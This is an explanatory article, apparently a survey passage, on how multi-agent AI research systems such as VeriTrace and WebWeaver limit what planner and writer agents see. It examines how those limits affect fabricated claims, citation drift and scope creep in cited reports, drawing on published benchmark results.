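# Limiting what each AI agent sees when a team of agents writes a report

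## How teams of AI agents write reports, and how the reports go wrong

A deep research system is software that answers a user's question by searching the web and writing a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such systems, and several research groups publish free ones. These systems run on large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece from the text they are given. Many split the job among several agents, each a language model with its own role, instructions and defined input. The pipeline is the fixed order in which agents pass work to one another, from the search to the finished report.

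Anyone who splits the job this way has to decide how much of the collected material each agent sees. In some designs, the agents that plan the report see short summaries but not the source text, and each agent that writes a section sees only the evidence meant for that section. Designers hope that a writer given less material will invent less and stay on topic, but the restriction could reduce coverage, the share of the relevant collected facts that the finished report includes. To judge either effect, we need to know what the agents pass to each other and what kinds of mistakes appear in the finished report.

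### From a question to a report

*Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), divides the work into planning, developing search questions, exploring the web and generating the report. Suppose a town council asks for a report on how battery-electric buses have compared with diesel ones in cold places, covering only running costs and winter reliability.

The work starts with a planner, an agent that decides what to search for, what sections the report has, or what each section will claim. The planner starts with little more than the council's question. It breaks the question into smaller ones, such as how far the buses run on a full charge in January. A search agent receives one of these and turns it into queries. The search engine returns titles, web addresses and a line or two from each page, which the agent uses to choose which pages to open.

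A reader agent then receives the text of a page and the question that led to it. It writes a finding, a short statement of what the source says, and in many designs it also copies a verbatim quote. For example, if the bus operator in the imaginary town of Aldby wrote that "range fell by about a quarter on days below minus ten", the finding might read "Aldby: winter range down 25%." This finding leaves out "about" and replaces "days below minus ten" with "winter".

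Quotes, findings and page addresses go into the evidence store, a database filled during the search. In the *VeriTrace* system (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026), each record has a number, a quote, a finding, the requirement that the finding responds to, the page's address and the search task that produced the record. Such stores get large. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its planner often goes through more than 100 pages, or over 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words).

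The next step is the outline, though some systems write it before searching for anything. Some systems give the planner every page in full, and others give it only the findings. A careful outline lists evidence numbers beside each section. Assigning particular evidence to a section or claim before the writing starts is called binding.

A writer agent turns a section plan and its evidence into prose. It normally receives the plan, instructions on style and citation, some evidence and often the sections already written. With a full view, it may read all the evidence or the whole draft. With a restricted view, software removes some of that material from its input, so an agent writing about winter reliability, for example, doesn't see the records on running costs.

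Finally, an editing agent smooths the transitions in the assembled draft and cuts repetition. Sources can disappear at this stage too. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested how well research agents revise their own reports. OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations in revision, and 68% of the reports Perplexity's Sonar agent produced after reviewing its own work had no citations.

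### Three faults

A fabrication is a statement, figure or citation that no collected source supports. The council's report might state that maintenance costs in Aldby fell by 31%, when no page in the store mentions maintenance. The figure would still be a fabrication if it happened to be correct. A citation of a web page that does not exist is also a fabrication.

Citation drift occurs when a citation points to a real source that does not support the sentence it follows. For example, the report gives the cold-weather range correctly but links to the operator's page on ticket prices. The correct source is in the store, but a reader who follows the link cannot confirm the range. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between sources that do not exist and sources that do not support the text. A sentence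 can also make an unsupported claim and have a misleading citation, as this one would if the claim had grown into "range fell by a quarter all winter", which no source supports.

Scope creep occurs when a section or report covers matters outside its assignment. For example, the chapter on winter reliability includes two accurate, properly cited paragraphs on purchase subsidies, which the council did not ask about.

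These faults probably need different remedies. A writer tends to fabricate when it lacks evidence and fills the gap with what the model learned in training, so giving it even less material will not obviously help. Finding the missing fact, or letting the writer leave the gap, might help. With citation drift, the right record is already in the store and needs to be matched to the sentence. A checker that compares every statement with its source would catch both faults but would not flag the subsidies.

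Measurements support treating fabrication and misattribution as separate problems. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked each claim in a report against the pages it cited. If those pages didn't support the claim, they counted it as misattributed when something else the agent had retrieved did support it, and as fabricated when nothing did. OpenAI's agent fabricated 14.6% of its claims and misattributed 7.5%, while Salesforce's fabricated 10.6% and misattributed 21.4%. Fabrication rates across six agents ranged from 10% to 15%. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers chose their 100 questions to provoke such errors and also counted claims from the agents' working notes.

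Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, found a sharper contrast between two openly available systems on 100 tasks each. Open Deep Research drifted from the user's request in 51 runs and included unsupported content in 25. Step Deep Research drifted in 7 and included unsupported content in 80. The two systems ran on different models, so the contrast may have little to do with their designs. Drift in this count is also broader than scope creep, because it includes broken formatting instructions. Since it is measured against the user's request, it would miss a section that covers a neighbouring section's material.

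### Telling an agent to ignore material, and taking it away

There are two ways to keep the running costs out of the chapter on winter. The writer can receive the whole evidence store with an instruction to use only records 12, 15 and 19, or software can pass it only those three records. If the writer follows the instruction, both methods can produce the same chapter.

The instruction works only as far as the model follows it. A language model computes each word from all the text in its input, and a request to ignore part of that text is simply more text. Removal does not depend on the model's cooperation. A writer that never receives record 40 cannot copy from it, and anyone can confirm this by looking at the input, without having to judge the prose. (The writer may still know the same fact from training.)

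Experiments on short questions with a single right answer suggest that the mere presence of irrelevant text makes models less accurate. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that the more closely distracting text resembled the question, the more models reasoned and the less often they answered correctly. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces the interference to particular attention heads, the model components that determine which parts of the input influence each other. When these heads attended to irrelevant text, direct support for the correct answer fell. A common defence is to prompt the model to ignore such text. For medical questions, *EXCISE* (2026) instead finds and removes the distracting sentences.

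A small comparison in report writing does not show that removing material from an agent's view works better than telling the agent not to use it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests two changes to AI-Q, an open system from Nvidia in which a coordinating agent, the orchestrator, writes the final report. The first change was an instruction to the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. The second changed the orchestrator's input, replacing notes that a research agent had composed from several pages with extracts from the pages themselves. Citation recall, the share of statements needing a citation whose citations support them, rose from 64.5% to 69.6% with the instruction and to 69.7% with the new input. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their statements, rose from 87.6% to 91.0% and 94.1% respectively. With 50 tasks and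 standard errors of 2 to 4 points, even the gains over the original system are uncertain. The new input also replaced one kind of material with another without narrowing the topics the orchestrator could see, so it is at best a rough stand-in for a restricted view.

### DeepResearch Bench

Many comparisons of research agents use the same test, *DeepResearch Bench*, which has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 96,000 real queries to a chatbot with web search to learn which topics people want researched, then had specialists write tasks on those topics in roughly the same proportions. Each system writes one report per task and receives two sets of scores.

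RACE rates the quality of the report. A judge, itself a language model, decides how much four qualities should count for the task at hand: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It writes detailed criteria under each and scores the report side by side with a reference report on the same task. If the weighted totals are T for the report and R for the reference, then

RACE = T / (T + R),

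usually multiplied by 100. Equal totals give 50. A report that earns 7.2 against a reference's 8 gets 47.4, and near the middle of the scale one RACE point corresponds to a difference of about 4% in the underlying totals. Small gaps between systems therefore mean somewhat more than they seem to.

Du and colleagues selected the reference reports from the output of Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research as it stood in April 2025, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as expert reports. A score of 50 therefore means parity with a strong machine-written report from that time. The judge picked the same winner as human experts in 71% of paired comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another in 68%.

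Software removes the citation formatting before the judge reads a report, so RACE measures little about sourcing. FACT does measure it. A second model extracts every statement that has a web address, merges duplicates, and decides whether the text of the cited page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statements that are supported, averaged over tasks. Effective citations are the number of supported statements per task. An agent can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. In the original results, Gemini's agent averaged 111 effective citations at 81% accuracy, while Perplexity's averaged 31 at 90%. FACT doesn't count statements without citations, so a writer can fabricate claims in uncited sentences without lowering its citation accuracy. Neither RACE nor FACT has a separate measure of scope creep, though the instruction-following part of RACE comes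 closest.

In May 2026, DeepResearch Bench replaced its Gemini judges with GPT-5.5 for RACE and GPT-5.4-mini for FACT, because Google was about to retire Gemini-2.5-Pro. It has separate leaderboards for the old and new judges, and their scores are not directly comparable.

### How often reports contain unsupported statements

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models research and write cited reports on questions from a pool of 130. Software paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. A judge model then failed the sentence if the page contradicted it, did not contain its facts or left the matter uncertain. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of the sentences passed.

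Those pass rates are well below the 78% to 90% citation accuracy that Du and colleagues measured for four commercial agents a year earlier. Agents probably did not get that much worse. Onweller and colleagues used different counting rules, including a strict one that a citation at the end of a passage must support all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not the writer meant it to.

Hirsch and colleagues examined three open systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and traced the failures back through the pipeline to find their causes. Unlike FACT, they also counted statements that lack a needed citation as failures. They define hallucinations as statements that the responsible agent's own input did not support, which is close to fabrication.

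| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

In AI-Q's reports, 41.3% of the statements that needed a citation failed the test, and about 31% of the errors were hallucinations. Roughly one such statement in eight was therefore probably invented, and sourcing faults probably caused most of the other failures. MS-Agent's recall was low partly because its reports sometimes cited the numbers of internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit runs every agent on a small model, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached precise, made-up statistics to sources that did not contain them. Its RACE scores were still competitive with MS-Agent's. The judge behind these figures was also a language model, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.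 All the systems in both studies ran on models available by mid-2026, and newer models may do better.

The tracing also showed that in MS-Agent, the agent that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences. Its counterpart in AI-Q, which summarised all the pages returned for a query together, made mistakes in 62%. The two agents ran on different models, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the number of pages. But 85% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports originated later, with the orchestrator, the agent that put the final text together.

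## Designs that limit what planners and writers see

In AI-Q, most errors came from the one agent that assembled the whole report from the research notes. VeriTrace, which Zhao and colleagues built at the University of Cambridge, divides that job among an outline planner, a planner for each section and a writer for each section. Each agent receives different material, and only the writers receive the sources' original wording. Four other systems limit what their agents see in different ways and for different reasons.

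### How VeriTrace collects evidence

VeriTrace keeps its working notes in a graph. Each node is a concept the report should cover, and each link is a question to research. A node holds the findings so far and the criteria, the specific points a search still has to settle. In the council's report on buses, a node for winter reliability might have the criterion "range on a full charge in January".

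The search planner reads a text version of this graph. It sees each node's findings, contradictions between sources, obstacles such as paywalls, and page-quality scores. It sees no quotes. In one logged run, for example, the planner's notes listed the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund with the figure $2.1 trillion and a reference number, but none of the text behind the figure. According to Zhao and colleagues, this condensed view keeps the planner's input from growing with the whole graph. Each agent that runs searches sees only its own task and the findings from the node that led to it.

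A small model screens the search results by title and snippet, which in one configuration cut about 580 results per question to 148 pages. A reader agent then checks each remaining page against the criteria. For every criterion the page settles, it must return a one-sentence answer, the page's address and an exact quote of 200 to 500 characters, roughly 35 to 85 English words. VeriTrace drops any finding without such a quote. The Aldby operator's remark about cold days is only about 50 characters long, so the reader agent would have to quote the surrounding sentences too, and the writer would then see the remark in context.

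The rule seems to depend on the reader model following its instructions, which forbid reporting a finding without an exact quote. Zhao and colleagues describe no step in which software checks that the quote appears in the page, though such a check would be simple to write. Without it, a misquotation can enter the store as if it were the source's own words.

Criteria could also make the reader miss anything the planner did not think to ask about, so the reader keeps a separate list of important points outside the criteria. In a search for the world's richest governments, one point on this list was that state pension funds may be larger than national wealth funds.

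The reader also rates each page from 1 to 5 on five qualities, which VeriTrace combines into two scores:

relevance score = 0.7 × relevance + 0.3 × currency

credibility score = 0.4 × authority + 0.35 × accuracy + 0.25 × purpose

The "purpose" rating is high for pages written to inform and low for pages written to sell or persuade. The annual report of Norway's fund received 4 for relevance, currency and accuracy, 5 for authority and 3 for purpose, so it scored 4.00 and 4.15. The planner uses averages of these scores to choose its next search. For instance, if the pages on a topic are relevant but not credible, it looks for the same fact in a more authoritative kind of source. A planner that cannot read the sources has to rely on another model's ratings of them.

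Findings that pass go into the evidence store as records with six fields.

| Field | Role when the report is written |
|---|---|
| Reference number | Planners bind it to claims, and writers cite it |
| Verbatim quote | Goes only to the section writer |
| Finding | States the source's point in a model's words |
| Criterion | Appears beside the number in the evidence index |
| Page address | Identifies the source and lets software merge duplicates |
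| Search task | Determines which sections may use the record |

The last field lets a section use every record from any search task that contributed a finding to one of its nodes. If a search about Norway's fund turns up one useful fact about Japan's, the section on Japan can use all the Norwegian records from that search.

### From the outline to the finished text

When the search ends, the outline planner reads the findings in the graph and an index of the available evidence, which lists the reference numbers and criteria for each node. It divides the report into sections and ties each one to particular nodes. It drops any proposed section that has too little evidence, so that no writer has to fill the space. This should remove one reason for writers to fabricate, but it could reduce coverage if the user asked for the dropped section. Zhao and colleagues set no minimum amount of evidence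 and leave the decision to the model.

A section planner then decides what the section will claim. It sees the findings for its own nodes, the plans for earlier sections without their citation marks, and an evidence index, which lists each reference number with the criterion it answers. For the Aldby record, the entry might read "12: range on a full charge in January". The planner writes a series of claims, skips any that an earlier section already makes, and attaches two to five reference numbers to each. The minimum of two may cause trouble when only one source reports a fact, because the planner then has to add a second number that contributes little or nothing.

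The section writer receives this plan, the quotes for the bound numbers, the user's question, the full outline and the end of the report so far (the last 15,000 characters by default). Software keeps all other quotes out of the writer's input. It also strips the citation marks from the earlier text, so the writer cannot copy a citation from another section. The writer can still repeat a fact from that text, but it may then have no reference number to cite for it.

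After the writer finishes, software compares every citation with the numbers bound to the section's claims. It deletes any citation that does not match and logs the deletion. The sentence stays in the report, perhaps with no citation. Under FACT, deleting a wrong citation can raise the report's citation accuracy even if the sentence is false.

The section planner fixes the claims before a writer sees the quotes. Suppose the planner reads the Aldby finding, "winter range down 25%", and plans to say that the buses lose a quarter of their range in winter. The writer then receives a quote that is only about days below minus ten. The writer should narrow the claim, but the abridged instructions that Zhao and colleagues publish do not cover conflicts between a quote and a planned claim.

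### Query 53, from search to paragraph

Zhao and colleagues trace in detail one run on query 53 of DeepResearch Bench, which is about how the world's wealthiest governments invest. The report scored in the top quarter of VeriTrace's English-language reports, so it probably shows the system performing better than usual.

The planner began with three nodes: a list of the wealthiest governments, how they manage their money, and how they divide it among assets. The first search returned 42 addresses and 13 findings, which suggested that sources usually describe one investor at a time and cover management and allocation together. The planner therefore replaced the two thematic nodes with nodes for four investors: Norway's fund manager NBIM, China's state investors, Japan's pension fund GPIF and the US federal system. It didn't need quotes for this decision because the findings were enough to show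 how the sources were organised.

The 13 pages on NBIM averaged 3.9 for relevance and 4.4 for credibility. Both averages were above 3.5, the threshold at which the planner looks for finer detail in the same kind of source, so the planner sent a search agent to NBIM's official exclusion guidelines. The agent was to find, among other things, the share of revenue from coal at which the fund excludes a company.

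By the end of the search, the store held 594 records with 103 distinct reference numbers. The outline planner set up 8 sections, and the section planners wrote 52 claims for them. At 200 to 500 characters each, the 594 quotes would total 119,000 to 297,000 characters, or very roughly 30,000 to 75,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4, one of the models that VeriTrace can run on, accepts about a million tokens, so the designers would not have needed to withhold quotes from the writers just to fit the input limit.

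A section on changes in how the funds are governed could draw on the nodes for Norway, Japan and the list of governments. Its planner attached reference 64 to a claim about Norway pausing its exclusion decisions. The evidence for those three nodes did not include that reference, so software removed the reference before the claim reached the writer.

Zhao and colleagues present this as an example of the safeguard working, but they do not report whether page 64 supported the claim. If it did, the filter deleted a correct citation because the page came from a search for a different part of the graph. They also do not explain where the planner got the number. Findings in the graph have their own reference numbers, so the planner may have copied one of those. It may also have made the number up. With 103 numbers in use, an invented one could easily match a real page.

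The traced paragraph comes from the report's second section. According to it, NBIM's guidelines exclude companies that earn more than 30% of their revenue from mining thermal coal, and the same threshold applies to coal-fired power. Serious environmental damage or systematic human-rights violations can also lead to exclusion. The paragraph cites references 19, 21 and 27, which lead to NBIM's guidelines and a regulation from Norway's finance ministry. Both documents came from the search the planner aimed at the guidelines. A reader can therefore follow each citation to an official source, but can't check from the example that the stored passages contain the 30% figure, because Zhao and colleagues name the documents without printing the quotes.

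The planner's log makes that gap more important. When the planner ended the search, it listed the coal threshold among the facts that further searching could not find because, it said, NBIM's rule was "qualitative, not quantitative". Yet the finished report gives a number. The store may have contained the figure and the planner overlooked it, which could happen more easily when a planner reads only findings. Or the writer may have supplied a figure that was not in its evidence. The first explanation seems more likely, since the search had gone to the document that sets out the rule.

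### Contradictions in the description

Zhao and colleagues give two accounts of what the writer sees. In their appendix on the writing process, it receives only the quotes for the bound numbers, and software filters out all other records. In their summary of the agents' instructions, it receives all the quotes and findings available to its section. The larger set could allow citation drift, because the writer could take a figure from a quote that the planner had bound to no claim and attach a permitted number to it, and the filter would let that citation through.

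The accounts of the evidence store also conflict. In the main text, records enter the store without further processing by a language model, but the list of agents includes a verifier that compares each answer with its quote and rejects or corrects the answer before the record enters. Both could be true if "further" means after the verifier has finished. The planners work from findings, so anyone copying the design would need to know whether a second model checks those findings first.

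It is also unclear what each reference number refers to. The formal definition gives every record its own number, but in the appendix all records from the same page share one, which would explain how 594 records could have 103 numbers. The coal paragraph suggests that records from the same page can have different numbers, because it has three numbers for two documents, although one document might have appeared at two addresses.

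The amount of evidence the writers received in query 53 depends on whether each number referred to one record or to a page. The planners could bind at most five numbers to each of 52 claims, or 260 in total. If each number referred to one record, more than half of the collected quotes never reached a writer. If each referred to a page, binding it might have given the writer every quote from that page, nearly six on average, including some on other subjects.

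Zhao and colleagues describe the filter as software that cleans up finished prose, but the log shows reference 64 being deleted from a plan before any prose existed. VeriTrace probably has a filter at both stages. The paper links to a code repository, and reading the code that assembles the writer's input would settle most of these questions.

Zhao and colleagues did not test any of these limits separately. Their ablations changed how VeriTrace searches and organises its notes, but left the evidence store and the writing process unchanged. They acknowledge that the system cannot fully prevent citation drift. Its citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench was 68% or 73%, depending on the backbone model.

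### Four other designs

WebWeaver, which Li and colleagues built at Alibaba, has one planner and one writer. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud's post-training team, 2026) describes a system that writes all chapters at the same time. *RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) presents a system for organisations that cannot send confidential documents to an outside provider. It works from the organisation's own files and runs small models on local machines. *RhinoInsight* (Lei, Si and colleagues, 2025) adds a checklist and an "evidence audit" to a more conventional research agent.

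| System | What the planner sees | Evidence the writer sees | What the writer sees of the rest of the report | Stated reason for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrace | Findings and page scores | Quotes bound to the section's claims | Full outline and the end of the earlier text | Zhao and colleagues: citation drift, and a short input for the planner |
| WebWeaver | Page summaries | Evidence that it fetches by the numbers in the outline | Full outline and earlier sections | Li and colleagues: limited attention, and interference between sections |
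| SearchArt | Page summaries, key findings and the outline | Evidence tagged for its chapter | Only its own chapter's outline | *SearchArt*: noise, and inputs that grow too long |
| RH-RAG | Summaries of long document segments | Five passages of original text | Two short summaries of the earlier text | Singh: small models handle long inputs poorly |
| RhinoInsight | At first only the question, later compressed notes | Audited evidence for each item in the outline | The outline | Lei and colleagues: noise and traceability |

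The main motive for RH-RAG is privacy, which is why Singh uses local models. But the planner and the writer run on the same private machines, so privacy does not explain why they see different things.

WebWeaver's planner has not read most of the evidence it assigns. It works from summaries and lists evidence by number under each section of its outline. In an average run on DeepResearch Bench, the system extracted about 67,000 tokens of evidence and wrote 15,000 tokens of summaries. Li and colleagues are inconsistent about what the planner sees. In one passage, they write that the search tool returns the evidence along with the summaries, which would give the planner a much fuller view.

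The writer in WebWeaver also has more freedom than the one in VeriTrace. It requests evidence by number as it reaches each section, and Li and colleagues mention nothing that would stop it from requesting evidence that belongs to other sections. Software limits what the writer sees only after the section is complete, by replacing the fetched evidence with a placeholder. The writer can then reread its own prose but not the quotes behind it.

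SearchArt clears all the planner's material before the writing starts. Each chapter's writer gets the user's request, its part of the outline and the evidence tagged for it. Because the writers work in parallel, none of them can see what the others have covered. Li and colleagues reject this arrangement because they think sections written separately often clash in content and style. The Huawei team prefers it because it is faster and keeps irrelevant material out of each chapter.

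A final agent in SearchArt reads all the chapter drafts and edits them into one text. The team lists the drafts as this agent's input and does not mention the evidence, so the agent may be editing sentences it cannot check. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, OpenAI's agent also lost supported claims and citations during revision. Code then builds SearchArt's reference list from the stored records, which keeps the entries consistent with the evidence store but cannot restore a citation that the final agent has dropped.

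In RH-RAG, the planner reads summaries of segments 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long and writes a few keywords for each section. A similarity search then finds the five original passages that best match the keywords and passes them to the writer. The planner therefore does not have to assign evidence it has not read. But the writer never sees passages ranked below the top five, even if one contains a fact the section needs.

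RhinoInsight assigns citations after drafting the text, the opposite order from VeriTrace. A model writes the first checklist and outline from the question alone, then revises the outline as evidence arrives. Once the draft is done, a critic model ranks the stored evidence by relevance, quality, timeliness and consistency, and attaches the best of it to specific passages.

RhinoInsight's critic can compare a quote with the sentence as written, whereas VeriTrace's section planner has to attach a number to a claim without reading the quote. The drawback of RhinoInsight's order is that the writer may produce a sentence from memory and the critic may then find a source that merely resembles it. It is also unclear how much RhinoInsight restricts what the writer sees. Lei and colleagues write that drafting relies only on audited evidence, but their formula for the drafting step takes the system's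 whole memory as input.

Of the reasons in the table, noise and limited attention are weaknesses of particular models, so they become weaker reasons to hide material as models get better at handling long inputs. Traceability remains a good reason however capable the writer is, because a record of exactly which quotes each writer received helps a person check the report.

The teams differed greatly in how thoroughly they tested these limits. Li and colleagues compared WebWeaver's writer with one that received the entire evidence store. Singh varied how much of the earlier text the writer saw. When it saw none, later sections contradicted or lost track of earlier facts, while giving it the full text made longer documents worse. The two short summaries worked best, but Singh gives no figures for this comparison.

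Lei and colleagues removed RhinoInsight's evidence audit and tested the system on DeepConsult, a set of business questions. The system's win rate against OpenAI's agent fell from 68.5% to 30.1%. Besides restricting what the writer sees, the audit summarises evidence, updates the outline and selects citations, so the restriction may account for little of the drop. The experiments in *SearchArt* measure the complete system and the effects of training its model, but do not test the separation between chapters.

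## What a restricted view guarantees, and what it does not

Some effects of a restricted view follow from the software, whichever model the agents use, so we can work them out without an experiment. Others depend on what the models do with the text they receive.

### What the filter guarantees

Let B be the set of reference numbers bound to a section, and C the set of numbers that the writer cites in its draft. A filter like VeriTrace's deletes every citation outside B, so the finished section cites only

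C ∩ B,

the numbers that belong to both sets. Suppose the planner bound records 12, 15 and 19 to the council's chapter on winter reliability, and the writer cited 12, 15 and 40. The finished chapter cites 12 and 15. However poorly the model follows instructions, the works cited in the section are always contained in B.

This guarantee holds only if the filter recognises every form of citation. VeriTrace's filter looks for reference numbers in a fixed format, so it would miss a phrase like "according to the Aldby operator's annual report". Each number must also keep pointing to the same source, and no later agent may add citations.

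If every number in B leads to a page that the reader agent opened, the filter also rules out citations of pages that don't exist. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI investment research, describes a report that gave the right price for Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, $35 billion, but linked to a page that the researchers could not find even in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. In another example, a report stated that Britain's competition authority closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, and cited the authority's page on the case. That page gives the closing date as 3 November. If the page had been in B, the filter would have kept the citation even though the date was wrong.

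Citations of real sources often fail in this way. For *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which poses unsolved biomedical research questions to AI agents, a judge model checked 4,649 citations of papers that exist. It found that 37.4% of them fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did not support it. (A second judge put the last figure at 10.6%.)

The guarantee is even weaker for sentences without citations. A section that cites nothing satisfies it automatically, because the empty set is contained in every B, so the filter would delete nothing even if the writer invented the whole section.

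### Sentences written from memory

A writer that receives only three quotes can still draw on what the model learned in training. It can write a maintenance figure from memory and cite record 15, which the filter allows. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. The model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that seems to fit. For example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany might cite a page confirming that it is Berlin, or a page that only praises Berlin's nightlife. The answer came from memory in both cases, but a reader who checked the citation would reject only the second.

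Wallat and colleagues tested for this by copying a few words of a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asking the question again. They concluded that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning the model had not really relied on the cited passage. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller model and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After they copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer and cited the summary.

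On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of the model's citations moved to the planted passage, compared with 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. These rates are hard to compare with the original 57%, because Wallat and colleagues used a different model and counted only answers that contained the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan found that the same words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them. Their own result shows that citations sometimes follow matching words, but not that the answers came from memory.

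Binding each claim to a record reduces the number of passages a citation could wrongly point to, but it also means that the section planner chooses the citations without having read the quotes. The planner matches a claim to a short label such as "change in running costs", so it could easily bind a claim about maintenance to a record with that label whose quote mentions only fuel.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) found that this kind of matching often goes wrong when systems look for sources after writing. In two systems that found some or all of their citations afterwards, 34 of 193 and 28 of 244 sampled citations failed. In most of these failures, the cited passage shared keywords with the sentence but did not support it. When a model rewrote quotes it had already selected, 23 of 998 failed. The systems differed in other ways, but the comparison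 favours giving the writer the quotes before it writes, as VeriTrace does.

### How "two of nine regions" disappears

Suppose a transport ministry's page contains the sentence "costs fell 12% in two of nine regions". The reader agent copies the sentence correctly into record 18 but writes the finding as "costs fell 12%". The section planner sees the finding and the label "change in running costs". It plans the claim that electric buses cut running costs by 12% and binds record 18 to it. If the nine regions spent equal amounts and nothing changed in the other seven, total costs fell by only 2.7%.

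Models often drop this kind of detail. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. A summary counted as too broad if it dropped a quantity such as "75% of patients", moved a result from the past to the present tense, or turned a result into a recommendation. Three of the models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Dropping a quantity was the most common change. Claude models overgeneralised in 20% of cases or fewer.

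Asking for accuracy did not help. On medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o's rate was 45% when it was simply asked for a summary and 60% when it was told to avoid inaccuracies. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and a change of tense is often harmless, so these rates probably overstate how often a current reader agent would make a serious error. They are still a reason to check findings against their quotes before a planner uses them.

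The planner can introduce errors even if every finding is accurate. If one finding is that costs fell and another is that the operator bought new buses, the planner might plan the claim that the new buses caused the saving. The quotes behind those findings do not show this, even when combined. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, allows its judge to accept a claim that several sources support jointly, but not to fill in missing premises.

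The writer is the first agent after the reader to see the ministry's words. If it has to include every planned claim, it will probably write that costs fell 12% and cite record 18, and the filter will keep the citation. The same instructions in *CompareDR* require the judge to preserve denominators and qualifications, so the judge could rate the sentence as partially supported at best.

If the writer may change the claim, it can write that costs fell 12% in two of nine regions. If it may also drop claims, it can leave the figure out of a section that needs a national total. VeriTrace's published instructions call for one claim per paragraph and include neither permission. Adding both would take a sentence or two, though nobody has measured how often a writer would use them correctly.

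Even a good correction may not reach later sections. In VeriTrace, each section planner reads the plans for earlier sections, which still contain the original claim. The planner for a later section on payback periods could build on the 12% saving even after the writer has narrowed that claim. The later writer sees the end of the earlier text and might notice the conflict, but it won't have the ministry's quote unless its own planner also bound record 18.

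Errors travel this way in existing systems. Hirsch and colleagues traced one false claim in AI-Q from the search agent that invented it, through a research agent's notes, to the final report. The later agents had reported their input faithfully. It is less clear how often this happens. Zhan and colleagues found that only 0.2% to 1.8% of the steps that research agents planned were based on earlier invented content, but they counted planned steps, not claims in a report.

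### Quotes out of context

The writer can restore the two regions only if the quote mentions them. Suppose the ministry's page instead reads: "Two of the nine regions had completed the changeover by March. Costs there fell 12%." If a reader agent starts copying at the second sentence, its quote is accurate, but the writer can't tell what "there" refers to. VeriTrace's 200-character minimum would not help if the agent reached it by copying the text that follows.

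*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) looked for such faults in 1,600 news summaries made entirely of text copied from the original articles. People found at least one fault in 30% of the summaries. One summary placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the top of Everest.

Most of the faults were less serious. In 15.4% of the summaries, a word such as "he" or "that" had nothing to refer to, and in 10.7% a sentence lacked the context that a word such as "but" requires. These faults leave the reader unsure but add no false claims. At most 5% of the summaries had words that referred to the wrong thing or false connections like the one about the climbers. The systems also joined sentences from different parts of an article, which a reader agent copying one continuous passage would not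 do.

Other measurements give lower rates. Hirsch and colleagues had a judge model compare extracts with their full pages. The judge marked 3.8% of AI-Q's extracts and 6.4% of MS-Agent's as missing context they needed. Worledge and colleagues asked people to check answers composed mostly of quotes, and only 3 of 1,383 citations failed, each by taking a quote out of context. One, in an answer on Indian property law, quoted a statement that the source had listed as a multiple-choice option.

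The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) offers a useful standard for fact-checking, which treats missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false, or the reverse. Leaving out a first name usually doesn't affect the verdict, but leaving out the regions does, because the full passage does not support a general fall of 12%.

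A complete quote can also mislead when another source disagrees with it. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) acknowledges that a system that quotes evidence can still choose only the quotes that suit its claim. A restricted view makes the omission harder for the writer to notice. If record 12 reports a large loss of range and record 40 reports almost none, a writer that receives only record 12 has no reason to doubt it. The planner could catch the conflict, but only if the findings preserve it.

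Negative claims are another weak point. To write that no operator reported a breakdown below minus twenty, an agent needs to know what all the operators reported. An agent that has seen only three quotes can't support this claim, even if none of them mentions a breakdown. It should limit the claim to the sources it has seen, or leave it to an agent that can search the whole store.

### Sentences that lose their citations

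When VeriTrace's filter deletes the only citation in a sentence, the sentence stays. The writer may have invented both the fact and the citation number, mistyped the number of a bound record that does support the sentence, or used the number of a real source that the planner didn't bind.

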